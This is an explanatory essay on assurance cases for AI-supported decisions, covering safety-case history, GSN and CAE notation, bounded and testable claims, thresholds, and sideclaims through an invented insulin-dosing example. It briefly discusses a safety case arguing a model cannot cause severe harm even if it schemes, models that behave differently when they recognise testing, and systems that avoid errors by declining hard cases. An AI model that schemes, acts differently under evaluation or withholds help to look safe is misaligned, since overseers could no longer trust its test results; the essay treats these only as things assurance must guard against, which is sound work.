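# Assurance cases for AI-supported decisions: bounded claims, testable sub-claims and evidence that expires

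## What an assurance case is and where the practice comes from

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Engineers write them for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and several safety researchers now propose them for systems that contain AI.

An MOT certificate is a much smaller claim of the same sort. In the United Kingdom, most cars above a certain age need this roadworthiness test every year. According to nidirect's *The MOT certificate*, a page of the Northern Ireland government's website, the certificate relates only to the condition of the testable items at the time of the test. It is not evidence of the car's condition on any other day, or of its general mechanical condition. A brake pipe can begin to leak the week after a pass. Matters of Testing, a government blog about the MOT, explains that British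 law therefore separately requires a car to have a valid certificate and to be roadworthy. The certificate lapses after a year, and the car then needs another test.

The certificate doesn't explain why passing those checks makes a car safe enough. Lawmakers decided that question when they chose the checks. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes such prescriptive rules as "a third party expression of a high-level safety argument". Nobody has settled on a list of checks for a new kind of system, so the people who want to use it have to write out the argument themselves.

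### The parts of a case

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard on the subject, defines an assurance case as something others can audit, which argues convincingly and soundly for a claim from tangible evidence in a given context. When the claim concerns safety, the usual name is a safety case. The parts are these:

- A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. It can carry its own limits. The standard's examples include a memory board with a failure rate below one in a thousand per year, and an authentication certificate that is valid until a named date.
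- The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, usually by way of smaller claims, or sub-claims.
- Evidence is a test report, a field record, a design document or the like. ISO/IEC/IEEE ask for four things in each item: the material itself, the scope within which it applies, its uncertainty, and the assumptions that go with it.
- Context fixes what the words of the claim refer to, for example which version of the system and which users.
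- An assumption is a statement that the author relies on without offering support for it.

Kelly, whose work at the University of York shaped much of current practice, found that people writing industrial safety cases often neglected the argument. They would supply hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how separate failures combine into an accident) without explaining how these related to safety. Context matters just as much, because almost any object, such as the house brick in Kelly's example, is dangerous in the wrong setting.

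In the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, "sound" means that all the premises are true and that the conclusion must then be true. Real cases rarely meet this standard. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, describes most safety arguments as inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want a stricter approach, in which each step from sub-claims to claim should generally follow by logic and the author writes any condition the step needs beside it as a separate claim, called a sideclaim. This is more work for the author, but it lets reviewers check each condition. It therefore seems the better rule for AI, where a condition can stop holding without anyone noticing.

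The international standard covers only the structure and terminology of an assurance case and places no requirements on the quality of its contents, so a case can conform to the standard and still be wrong.

### From following rules to arguing safety

Hawkins traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the loss of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 people died on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into Piper Alpha made 106 recommendations. They included a new requirement that operators produce a safety case for every offshore installation and have the regulator accept it, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991).

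Regulations followed in 1992. They required operators to show that they had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that they had reduced or would reduce the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation without an accepted safety case. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reviewed the regulations' early effects in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

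Kelly describes the change as a shift of responsibility. Operators had previously claimed safety by satisfying the regulator's rules, but now they had to supply an adequate argument for it. Kelly notes that safety standards existed before these accidents, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically and thoroughly.

It is hard to say whether the change made platforms safer. The Health and Safety Executive reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. But the risk figures came from a limited number of the safety cases, and other things had changed since the disaster. Of 21 companies in the management survey, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others mainly credited Cullen's report. Managers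 also complained of bureaucracy. Their complaint has some force, because an official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft dismissed its safety case as essentially paperwork.

Later research has not filled the gap. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor, consisting largely of interviews, self-reports and accounts of individual projects. They add that most other safety methods have the same problem, because large engineering projects are hard to run twice. The argument for safety cases therefore rests mainly on plausible reasons why they should help.

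Engineers borrowed the form of these arguments from a model of everyday reasoning that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out in the 1950s. In the car example, the data are the test results, and the claim is that the car is fit to drive. The warrant connecting them is that cars that pass these checks are generally fit to drive. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) describes a warrant as a general rule that permits the step from one sort of ground to a corresponding claim, and notes that people do not always state it. Backing, such as accident records, supports the warrant. A qualifier such as "presumably" marks how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal names an exception, such as a part that has broken since the test.

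Two groups turned these ideas into diagrams. Researchers at York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and users from industry and universities now maintain it through the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield did similar work at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, which led to claims-arguments-evidence notation (CAE). Both groups wanted readers to be able to follow an argument without having to extract it from prose. Kelly reproduces a passage from a real safety case that has so many cross-references that it is hard to understand.

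### One tree in two notations

Hawkins gives the small example of an insulin infusion pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Three pieces of context define the terms of this claim. "The pump" means the device in the design document, as the maker ships it to wholesalers. "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.

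The second level has a sub-claim for each hazard, stating that the pump adequately addresses the risk of hypoglycaemia (blood sugar that is too low), hyperglycaemia (too high) or infection. For the evidence at the third level, suppose that the hypoglycaemia sub-claim rests on a bench-test report showing that the pump stopped at its maximum dose, the hyperglycaemia sub-claim on tests of the blockage alarm, and the infection sub-claim on a sterility report.

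| Part of the tree | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The pump is adequately safe for routine use | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Reasoning: take the hazards one at a time | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| The pump adequately addresses the risk of hypoglycaemia | Goal | Claim, as a sub-claim |
| Bench-test report | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
| Meaning of "routine use" | Context | Wording of the claim |
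| The hazard log lists every credible hazard | Assumption (oval marked A) | A further claim beside the argument |

A GSN reader follows the arrows down from the top. The diagram starts with the claim that the pump is adequately safe, which leads to an argument over each hazard in the log and, for hypoglycaemia, to the bench-test report. In CAE the arrows run upward. The bench-test report is evidence that the pump addresses the risk of hypoglycaemia, and this sub-claim and the other two support the claim that the pump is adequately safe. The content is the same in both notations, and Rushby (2016) notes that a goal in GSN is a claim in CAE.

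The two notations differ at the bottom of the tree. The GSN rules don't allow a strategy between a goal and its evidence, whereas Rushby's generic diagram has an argument step there. That step is the natural place to explain why a bench test is evidence about pumps on a ward. A GSN author can put the explanation in a justification attached to the goal, but it is easier to forget there. In either notation, the diagram only records what its author asserts, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of the argument.

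### What changes when the decision uses AI

Now suppose a learned model reads the patient's record and suggests an insulin dose, and a nurse decides whether to enter it. This is an AI-supported decision. The top claim could keep nearly the same wording, but much of the earlier support for it no longer applies.

In conventional engineering, the lower part of the tree depends on a specification, a description of how the system should work, against which engineers check what they have built. Bloomfield and Rushby report that this checking has an excellent record in aviation. They attribute no accident of a modern aircraft to a failure at that stage; the fatal mistakes came earlier, when engineers decided what the system had to do to be safe. A learned model has no full specification to check against, and its developers cannot explain in detail how it produces a given output. They can still test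 it from outside, with random inputs and deliberate attempts to make it fail, but Bloomfield and Rushby think that such tests alone give very low confidence. They propose adding simpler components that engineers can check thoroughly. For the insulin model, one such component would be a fixed upper limit on the dose.

Existing safety standards are hard to extend to machine learning. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, examined the tables in these standards that prescribe measures for programmed software, with more measures where the risk is higher. Similar tables for machine learning would need measures as effective as the existing ones, but the standards never state how effective those are. Adler and Klaes also found a gap in performance. The target at the strictest safety level is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000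 demands, while models for common classification tasks made an error between once in ten cases and once in a thousand. Better models can narrow that gap, but the effectiveness of the existing measures would still be unstated, which is a good reason to make a separate safety argument for each system, as Adler and Klaes propose.

The hospital may not control the model either. A supplier that provides it over a network can replace it without changing the product name, and earlier test results then describe a model no longer in use. Bloomfield and Rushby count the delivery of updates among the risks of AI services and compare it to the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world.

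An unchanged model can still go out of date when its setting changes. Adler and Klaes describe a safety function that detects workers with an infrared camera, on the assumption that body heat shows through their clothing. If the firm issues thicker winter jackets, that assumption may fail even though the software is the same. The insulin model might similarly go out of date if it is used in a new ward with sicker patients, or if the laboratory starts reporting blood sugar in a different unit. ISO/IEC/IEEE therefore expect the owner to maintain a case as the system, its environment and its use change.

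What happens to the patient depends on the nurse as well as the model's accuracy, because the nurse may catch a wrong suggestion or ignore a correct one. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against drawing the boundary of the system around the algorithm. They note that people adapt to a system and find uses for it that its designers did not intend. The American aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane. By the same reasoning, a claim about an AI-supported decision should cover the configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, data, tools, safeguards, users and setting.

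### Trust and justified reliance

"Trust" is too imprecise a word for the purpose of an assurance case, because it blurs thinking that a model works well with relying on what it suggests, and neither shows whether the model is right. A nurse with thirty patients may enter the doses a model suggests without trusting it, because there is no time to work out each one by hand. A doctor who admires the same model may never open it.

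The claim that reliance is justified is about the configured system, and evidence can count for or against it. For example, the claim might be that nurses on a particular ward who use suggestions from a particular version of the model will, until a set date, enter dangerous doses less often than a stated rate.

The early offshore studies show how easily trust can be confused with safety. Workers told the researchers that they felt more confident now that every installation needed an accepted safety case. They could have felt this way even if the platforms had been no safer than before, so the Health and Safety Executive had to look at risk separately, with different data.

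In Bloomfield and Rushby's more useful view, assurance should give the people who deploy a system the reasons to trust it, the assumptions and limits of that trust, and hence the conditions under which they should use the system. A case that does this will sometimes lower trust. If it records that nobody tested the insulin model on children, the ward has a reason to stop using the model for children, even if the staff think highly of it.

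## Stating a claim narrow enough to test

Nobody can test the claim that an insulin system is trustworthy, because its wording is compatible with any result. If a nurse follows a suggestion and enters a dangerous dose, the system's defenders can reply that the patient was unusual, or that one error in ten thousand is acceptable. Good results are also hard to use, because it is unclear which patients the claim covers. If the model makes 500 correct suggestions for adults, the hospital learns little about how it performs for children.

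Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for evaluating AI systems, and asks for claims that set an observable boundary. One example is the claim that a check on the company's server rejects refunds above a set limit, whatever the model writes. A single refund above the limit would refute that claim.

Careful authors also write claims that are too wide. Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 about a model, called X, in a particular deployment, called Y. The top claim was that X would be unable to do severe harm there, even if its aims were misaligned (not the ones its developers intended). Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) calls it unusually explicit for a public case, but the reviewers could not tell what the claim covered. X might be the language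 model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. Y was "internal deployment", which might mean within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

They were also unsure whether the case had supported a decision to deploy the model or was a research exercise. People deciding whether to deploy a model have to settle such terms, even though researchers can leave them open.

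### Adding one limit at a time

The hospital can repair its claim by adding limits. The figures here are invented.

The claim starts with the system version, which is model 4.2 with the prompts, dose ceiling and screens in use on 1 March 2027. This excludes later models and prompts, so the claim doesn't seem to cover every update the supplier sends. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that a case also record what lies inside the system's boundary, what belongs to its environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change while the claim lasts. In its example, a company called RobotCorp assures its own configured coding agent and treats the underlying Gemini model as part of the environment. This fairly reflects what RobotCorp controls, but the claim should still name the model's version because the agent's behaviour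 depends on it.

The claim then specifies the population and setting, which are adult inpatients with type 2 diabetes on Ward 6. This excludes children, intensive care and every other hospital. Without this limit, the hospital might apply its results to patients for whom they don't hold. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a 2018 study of models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models' performance varied between hospitals, and there was evidence that they could exploit information specific to a hospital.

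The claim also has to state the role of the output in the decision. Here a nurse sees the suggested dose beside the patient's record and decides what to enter, so the claim does not cover sending the dose straight to a pump. If the claim leaves the role open, the hospital may treat tests of the model alone as evidence of how well nurses perform with it. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios in which language models performed strongly when tested alone. People who used the models, however, identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources. The opposite mistake is to treat a successful trial of nurses using the model as evidence that the model could act alone, when the nurses may have been catching its errors.

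The operating conditions might be that the blood-sugar reading is less than an hour old and that each nurse has at most eight patients. Without these conditions, a test on a quiet afternoon would seem to cover a night when one nurse is looking after twenty people. The ward should choose conditions that it can check at the time, because if the claim holds only "under normal conditions", its owner can dismiss any failure by saying that conditions were abnormal.

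The claim must replace "trustworthy" with a specific harm and an error threshold. The hospital could claim that nurses will enter a dangerous dose at most once in 1,000 entries, and define a dangerous dose as one at least 20% above the maximum that two diabetes specialists agree on for that patient. Other harms, such as doses that are too low, need their own claims. Unless the threshold is set in advance, the owner can look at the number of errors and then call it acceptable. The claim must also specify which event to count. Srivastava separates failures from harms. If the nurse catches a wrong suggestion, the model has failed but the patient is unharmed. Counting entered doses is reasonable because they are closer to injury than suggestions are and much easier to count than injuries.

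The claim can also state that dangerous doses will be no more frequent than in the six months before the ward introduced the system. This rules out a system that meets the threshold but does worse than the nurses did without it. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the old practice may also have been dangerous. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and found that "no worse than" claims often omit how well the baseline had been assured, or set no numerical threshold. If the ward has no usable records of its earlier errors, the claim should state that it makes no comparison.

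The last limit is the period, here 1 March to 31 August 2027. Without an end date, people may keep relying on the claim while patients, staff and software change. Google DeepMind expected its case to hold into the near future. The reviewers objected that its developers would meanwhile be working to add some of the abilities the case relied on the model not having, because those abilities also make a product more useful. The right length for the period depends on how quickly the evidence goes out of date.

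The whole claim now reads:

> This claim covers nurses on Ward 6 who use the insulin system (model 4.2, as configured on 1 March) to choose doses for adult inpatients with type 2 diabetes from 1 March to 31 August 2027. It applies when the blood-sugar reading is less than an hour old and each nurse has at most eight patients. Under these conditions, nurses will enter a dangerous dose at most once in 1,000 entries, and no more often than in the six months before 1 March.

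It is an awkward sentence, but anyone with access to the ward's records could work out what would count against it.

### The Validity Case

A claim can have all these limits and still be untestable. For example, an employer might claim that version 3 of a hiring model will identify diligent applicants for warehouse jobs in Leeds until June. The employer can't test this claim if nothing in the data measures diligence.

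Mukundan and colleagues propose a Validity Case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that an institution uses to justify a consequential decision about a person, for example in employment or healthcare. They build on the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and a 2017 Indian Supreme Court ruling that recognised privacy as a fundamental right. They derive from this ruling an institution's duty to justify what it infers about people, as well as how it collects their data.

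The institution must substantiate the claim, rely on it no further than the evidence allows, and give people an effective way to challenge and correct the result. Seven questions turn these duties into a procedure.

| Question | What the institution must show |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | The inference, population, setting, time horizon and role in the decision |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | How the inputs and labels arose, and whose outcomes are missing |
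| What could undermine the inference? | Rival explanations, omitted factors and any ambiguity that remains |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | That the people and workflow in the tests resemble those in actual use |
| What reliance is justified? | Benefits, harms and alternatives for the proposed action, and the limits on use |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named provider, deployer and assessor, and a reviewer who can disregard the output and correct the decision |
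| When must reliance change? | Which failures, complaints and changes call for a new check, and who can suspend use |

In their worked example, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically, using a model that predicts whether someone will stay for a year. The model predicted well for past employees, and managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The proposal makes three claims, and the evidence for each is incomplete. The forecast may not hold for all applicants, because the employer has outcomes only for people it hired. A low score does not show poor diligence, because people also leave over working conditions or for better jobs. Even an accurate forecast would not show that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment.

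For each claim, the assessor can reach one of four findings:

- The claim has no defensible meaning. The institution must reword or withdraw it before relying on it. The employer would have to drop the claim about diligence, including from its guidance to managers and the reasons it gives applicants.
- The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient. The institution must gather more evidence, narrow the use or hold off. Automatic rejection would have to wait on these grounds.
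- The evidence supports a bounded use. The institution may adopt that use only, with enforceable restrictions and monitoring, and subject to its other legal duties.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails. The institution must suspend the affected use, find out how far the problem extends and reconsider past decisions.

A claim is supported when there is evidence for it in a bounded use, refuted when there is contrary evidence, and unresolved when the evidence is insufficient. A claim without a defensible meaning cannot have any of these statuses, so it makes sense to check the meaning before testing the claim. The Validity Case is itself untested. Its proposers say future research should examine, among other questions, whether assessors would reach consistent findings.

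### The contents of a claim about a robot

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical machines, proposes that the top claim of an assurance case should identify:

- the system and model versions
- the task distribution, meaning the mix of jobs the robot will do
- the embodiment and tools, such as the robot's arm and gripper
- the operating domain, meaning where and under what conditions it works
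- the authority structure, meaning what the robot may do by itself and who can approve or stop an action
- the capability requirements, meaning how well it must do the job
- the criteria for acceptable risk.

A label such as "indoor operation" is too broad to define the operating domain. It leaves out the weight of the load, the types of object, how close people may come and who is supervising, all of which directly affect safety. A heavier load can change the robot's braking distance, so a trial with light boxes may provide little evidence about heavy ones. Tests with one gripper do not establish that the robot is safe with another.

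A robot that refuses every job will never hurt anyone, so the survey requires capability as well as acceptable risk. Its main measure is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. Evaluators count safe failures separately from tasks that the robot completes by breaking a safety rule. Under the insulin claim, the system could similarly lower its error rate by making no suggestion for difficult patients. The hospital could prevent this by also requiring a suggestion for at least 90% of eligible patients.

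The list contains no comparison or end date. The survey relies instead on a statement of which changes or observations call for restriction or a new check. Adding an end date is useful because it forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change.

### Setting the threshold before the test

In Srivastava's scheme, the owner fixes the highest tolerable error rate before the test, because a team that has already seen three dangerous doses in 1,000 entries can easily persuade itself that one in 200 was always acceptable. The claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the result, is no higher than that limit. Otherwise it stays unresolved. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which deals with AI models that recognise when someone is testing them, also asks evaluators to record in advance which side of the threshold is safe.

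The threshold should depend on how much harm is tolerable. If one entry in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, a ward that makes 60 entries a day can expect one about every 17 days. If the clinicians find that intolerable, the threshold is too loose. A stricter threshold needs a much larger test, but Srivastava starts from risk tolerance, which rules out choosing a rate just because the available cases can support it. If the hospital cannot afford the larger test, the claim remains unresolved.

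For some harms, no rate above zero is acceptable. The hospital might decide that the software must never suggest a dose above the fixed ceiling. A single violation would then refute the claim that the software meets this requirement.

It is less obvious who should choose the number. Bloomfield and Rushby treat tolerable risk as a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They note that people seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains. A 2025 Google DeepMind paper similarly left it to society to set the exact threshold for severe harm. The reviewers of its safety case replied that, even without a social consensus, the developer must state what scale of harm the case covers. The reviewers have the stronger argument, because a test requires a number and an outsider cannot review an unwritten threshold.

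But the developer should not choose the threshold alone. Mukundan and colleagues want evidence standards to draw on experts in the field and on what affected communities know about the consequences. They reject any universal accuracy threshold, because the right standard depends on how severe the errors are, how they are distributed, whether people can reverse them, and what the alternatives are. Where the possible harm is serious, Srivastava requires that the person who approves the system own neither the evaluation nor the business case. The same separation makes sense for the threshold. In the hospital, a safety committee that includes nurses and patients could hear from the supplier and then set the threshold, and a different team could run the test.

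### When the claim is too narrow

A hospital can also pass its test by claiming too little. Suppose the logs for April show 1,800 suggestions, of which 1,260 met every limit in the claim. Most of the other 540 relied on a blood-sugar reading more than an hour old. The claim may be true and well tested, but it doesn't apply to those 540 suggestions, which are 30% of the total.

This can happen innocently as working habits change, or because someone added "except overnight" to the claim after a run of errors at night. Narrowing the claim after a bad result is legitimate only if the ward then stops using the system overnight. *The Evaluation Differential* treats threshold claims similarly. When a claim holds under test conditions but fails in deployment, evaluators withdraw it for deployment and keep it only for the test conditions.

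The hospital can find the gap between claimed and actual use by checking each logged use against each limit and counting how often the ward breaks each one. Even a very high share of covered use does not show that the ward's use is safe, because the few uses outside the claim may be the dangerous ones.

Logs are also incomplete. They show that a nurse entered a dose, but perhaps not whether the nurse looked at the patient's record first. If nurses accept nearly every suggestion within two seconds, the claim that a nurse "decides what to enter" probably doesn't describe what happens on the ward. Someone has to watch a few shifts and ask the staff how they use the system. Mukundan and colleagues propose monitoring when staff override the output and what happens during review. They also hold institutions responsible for claims that an interface or a working practice conveys. If managers treat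 a retention score as a measure of character, the employer needs evidence that it measures character, even if that claim appears in no document.

When the hospital finds uses outside the claim, it can either prevent them or widen the claim and test the wider version. Mukundan and colleagues want restrictions to appear in interfaces and staff procedures, because a limit stated only in technical documentation may have little effect on what people do. The insulin software could, for example, withhold its suggestion when the reading is more than an hour old. If the hospital removes the one-hour limit from the claim without new tests, it will be relying on tests that never included older readings.

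## Splitting the claim into branches of evidence

The hospital could test its whole insulin claim by counting dangerous doses on Ward 6, but only once nurses were using the system on patients. Before then, the hospital can only test smaller claims, using old patient records, simulated shifts and deliberate attempts to break the software. It then has to show that these smaller claims are together enough to support the whole claim.

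Diagrams often leave that last part vague. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) lists several matters that a graphical argument leaves to expert judgment, including whether a claim needs all of its sub-claims or just one. Suppose a dose ceiling and a pharmacist's check both appear under the claim that no extreme dose reaches a patient. If the ceiling fails, a reviewer can't tell from the diagram whether the claim still stands.

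Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, removes this ambiguity. In every step, the sub-claims support the claim above only if all of them are true. An author who thinks either safeguard is enough must write a single claim that at least one of them will stop the dose. Authors may use only five kinds of step, and must explain in writing why the upper claim follows in each. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) justify this limit in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* by arguing that free-form arguments offer a bewildering choice and that a small set of steps makes cases more predictable. They also add a way to argue by negation.

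### The permitted steps

Concretion replaces vague wording with precise wording, as when the hospital replaced "trustworthy" with a limit of one dangerous dose in 1,000 entries. The hospital has to show that this limit captures what it meant by "trustworthy". *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate confidence in an AI agent's work, has a similar step. In its example, an agent repairs a function that calculates an average. The claim "the reported bug has been resolved" becomes a claim that the new loop handles every intended item exactly once. The two claims are equivalent only if the bug was in the loop.

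Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. The hospital might replace a claim about the software on the ward with one about the copy in its test laboratory. This works only if both copies have the same model, prompts, dose ceiling and data feeds.

Decomposition splits a claim into parts. The claim that nurses will rarely enter a harmful dose could become one claim about doses that are too high and another about doses that are too low. Those two parts don't cover the whole claim, because a nurse can also enter the right amount of the wrong type of insulin.

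Calculation works out one figure from others. Suppose that tests support three figures, all invented here. The model suggests a dangerous dose in one case in 500. After a dangerous suggestion, nurses still enter a dangerous dose a quarter of the time. After a safe suggestion, they enter a dangerous dose once in 4,000 cases. The overall rate is then

0.002 × 0.25 + 0.998 × 0.00025 ≈ 0.00075,

or three dangerous doses in 4,000 entries, which is within the limit. If nurses missed half of the dangerous suggestions instead of a quarter, the rate would be 1.25 in 1,000 and the claim would fail. The calculation also assumes that every entry starts with a suggestion and that all three figures come from conditions like those on the ward.

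Evidence incorporation connects a piece of evidence to a claim about what somebody measured, such as the claim that two diabetes specialists reviewed 2,000 suggestions for past Ward 6 patients and found none that was dangerous. This claim covers only past patients. The author needs a further step, usually a substitution, to get from "something measured" to "something useful", which here is a claim about the patients who will be on the ward from March to August.

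Bloomfield and Rushby show how easily that further step goes wrong with an example from the Second World War. American analysts had counts of bullet holes in aircraft returning from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines 1.11, which looked like a reason to put armour on the fuselage. But all these aircraft had survived, so the counts showed where an aircraft could take damage and still get home. Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. A ward that counts dangerous doses from incident reports could make the same mistake, because the reports cover only the errors that someone noticed.

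Negation, the later addition, uses what Bloomfield and Rushby call an exact defeater, the precise opposite of the claim above it. To show that no dose above the ceiling can appear on the screen, the author writes that such a dose can appear, lists the ways it could happen, and tries to rule out each one. The original claim is true if its opposite turns out to be false, false if the opposite turns out to be true, and unresolved if the attempt is inconclusive. Francis Bacon proposed testing scientific theories this way in 1620. Negation suits safeguards well because people trying to break something tend to look harder than people trying to confirm that it works.

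### What a sideclaim has to establish

All of these steps can need a sideclaim. For a decomposition, it usually has to establish that the list of parts is complete.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives a small example in which the upper claim is that a test process is sound. The three sub-claims are that the method of judging each result is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the software tested is the software people will use. The sideclaim is that nothing else threatens the soundness of the process, and it needs its own evidence, much as a list of hazards does. On Ward 6, someone might object that the specialists saw the model's suggestions before they chose their reference doses. None of the three sub-claims clearly covers this, so the case would need a fourth sub-claim or a broader version of one of the three.

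When a step divides a claim by hazard, the sideclaim is more demanding because it must state that the hospital has identified every hazard and considered the hazards both separately and in combination. A record of a diligent, well-accepted hazard analysis can support it. The author can also leave a sideclaim unsupported, as long as the case labels it as an assumption. For early drafts, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the placeholder sideclaim "something missing here" to remind everyone that the step is unfinished.

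Published arguments often omit the sideclaim. Lee and colleagues give an example of deductive reasoning about an AI system that evaluates documents. The premises are that the system has an approved risk classification, it has passed its fairness and robustness tests, only authorized users can change its settings, and staff detect incidents within 24 hours. The conclusion is that the system is acceptable and safe. This doesn't follow without a sideclaim that these four layers cover every important way the system could cause harm. None of them covers, for instance, a member of staff who accepts a wrong evaluation without reading the document.

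The sideclaim also affects what a failed test means. Suppose nurses miss half of the dangerous suggestions, which refutes the sub-claim that they miss at most a quarter. If the model makes a dangerous suggestion only once in 2,000 cases, the overall rate is still about one in 2,000 entries, and the top claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the upper claim as unsupported when a sub-claim is false, or "unresolved" in the terms used here. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* has a stricter rule, which requires each sub-claim to be necessary and all of them together to be sufficient, so one false sub-claim refutes the claim above it. This makes failures easier to interpret, but few practical claims can be split this way. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is the better default, and an author can mark the sub-claims that are necessary.

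Some sideclaims are known to be untrue. The calculation for Ward 6 uses one average figure for how often nurses miss a dangerous suggestion, although some nurses are more careful than others. *Understanding* (2026) calls such useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and suggests using sideclaims to justify them. The hospital could state that the differences between nurses are too small to push the overall rate above the limit, so that somebody can check a simplification that would otherwise be easy to overlook.

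### Ways to divide the tree

An author can divide the same claim by hazard, component, life-cycle stage or affected group. The choice affects which problems are easy to miss.

Dividing the claim by hazard, as in Hawkins's insulin pump example, keeps the argument focused on harm, but it depends on a complete list of hazards. Lee and colleagues consider a full list before use infeasible for AI systems, because people discover some abilities and failures only by testing in realistic conditions. If they are right, no evidence can fully support the sideclaim that the list is complete for such a system. The hospital can still state how and when it looked for hazards, and treat the list's completeness as an assumption to revisit.

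Dividing the claim by component suits a system with several owners. The supplier can provide evidence about the model, the hospital's software team about the data feed, and the ward about its nurses. It is also clearer where to look first after an update to one component. But sound components can still make an unsafe system. If the laboratory reports blood sugar in one unit and the model is designed for another, both components pass their tests but the patient gets the wrong dose. The connections between components therefore need their own sub-claims.

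A case for a simulation of British airspace shows how to do this. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, describe a digital twin, a virtual copy that people can update with data from the real system. NATS, the main British provider of air traffic services, is developing it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to train and test AI air traffic controllers. The top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Six notes define its terms, including which airspace it covers and what "sufficient accuracy" means. Four branches then follow the data:

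1. The data pipeline matches the real world.
2. The virtual airspace, when it replays past flights, matches the data from the pipeline.
3. The predicted flight paths match the replay.
4. The AI controllers that use the twin are accurate and realistic.

Each branch depends on the one before it, and this order helps the team locate errors. For example, the twin records aircraft positions only every six seconds. Comparing predictions with the replay can't reveal the resulting error, because both contain the same gaps. The team finds it in the second branch, by comparing the replay with the original data. The first branch covers a different kind of mistake, in which the records show "descend now" although the controller said "descend when ready". A simulated aircraft would then descend too early, even if the predictor worked perfectly. Keane and colleagues set out the evidence the team still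 has to produce and the thresholds that evidence must meet, but they do not yet claim that the twin has passed.

Dividing a claim by life-cycle stage helps to catch problems while they are still easy to fix. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in a fairness case for a tool that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. It divides the work into design, development and deployment, with four stages in each. Its diagram of a general case shows six claims (C2 to C7) and four pieces of evidence beneath a top claim (C1). The labels mainly illustrate the structure, and the paper gives wording for only a few example claims.

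Working through the stages leads Kaas and colleagues to decisions that a test of the finished tool might miss. The developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and filled in missing values, such as body mass index, with the average for other patients. They chose common types of model and the default performance measures in their software. Kaas and colleagues see nothing obviously unfair in using common models and default measures, but they want the case to justify all of these decisions. The averages deserve particular attention because, if one group of patients has more gaps in its records, the tool will treat its members as more typical than they are. The deployment stage also raises questions of fairness to clinicians, such as whether they have to watch for faults in the tool on top of their other work.

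The drawback of this division is that it tends to produce evidence about what the developers did. Meeting notes can show that a diverse team designed the tool, but they don't show that its predictions are equally good for men and women.

Dividing the claim by affected group addresses that question directly and can reveal a serious problem that an average hides. Suppose that one in ten entries on Ward 6 is for a patient with kidney disease. If these patients receive five dangerous doses per 1,000 entries and everyone else receives 0.5, the overall rate is 0.95 and the ward meets its limit, but patients with kidney disease face ten times the risk that other patients do. This division requires enough test cases for every group, and the author has to justify the choice of groups. Some patients also belong to several groups, so a tool could do well overall for older patients and for patients with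 kidney disease but badly for older patients with kidney disease.

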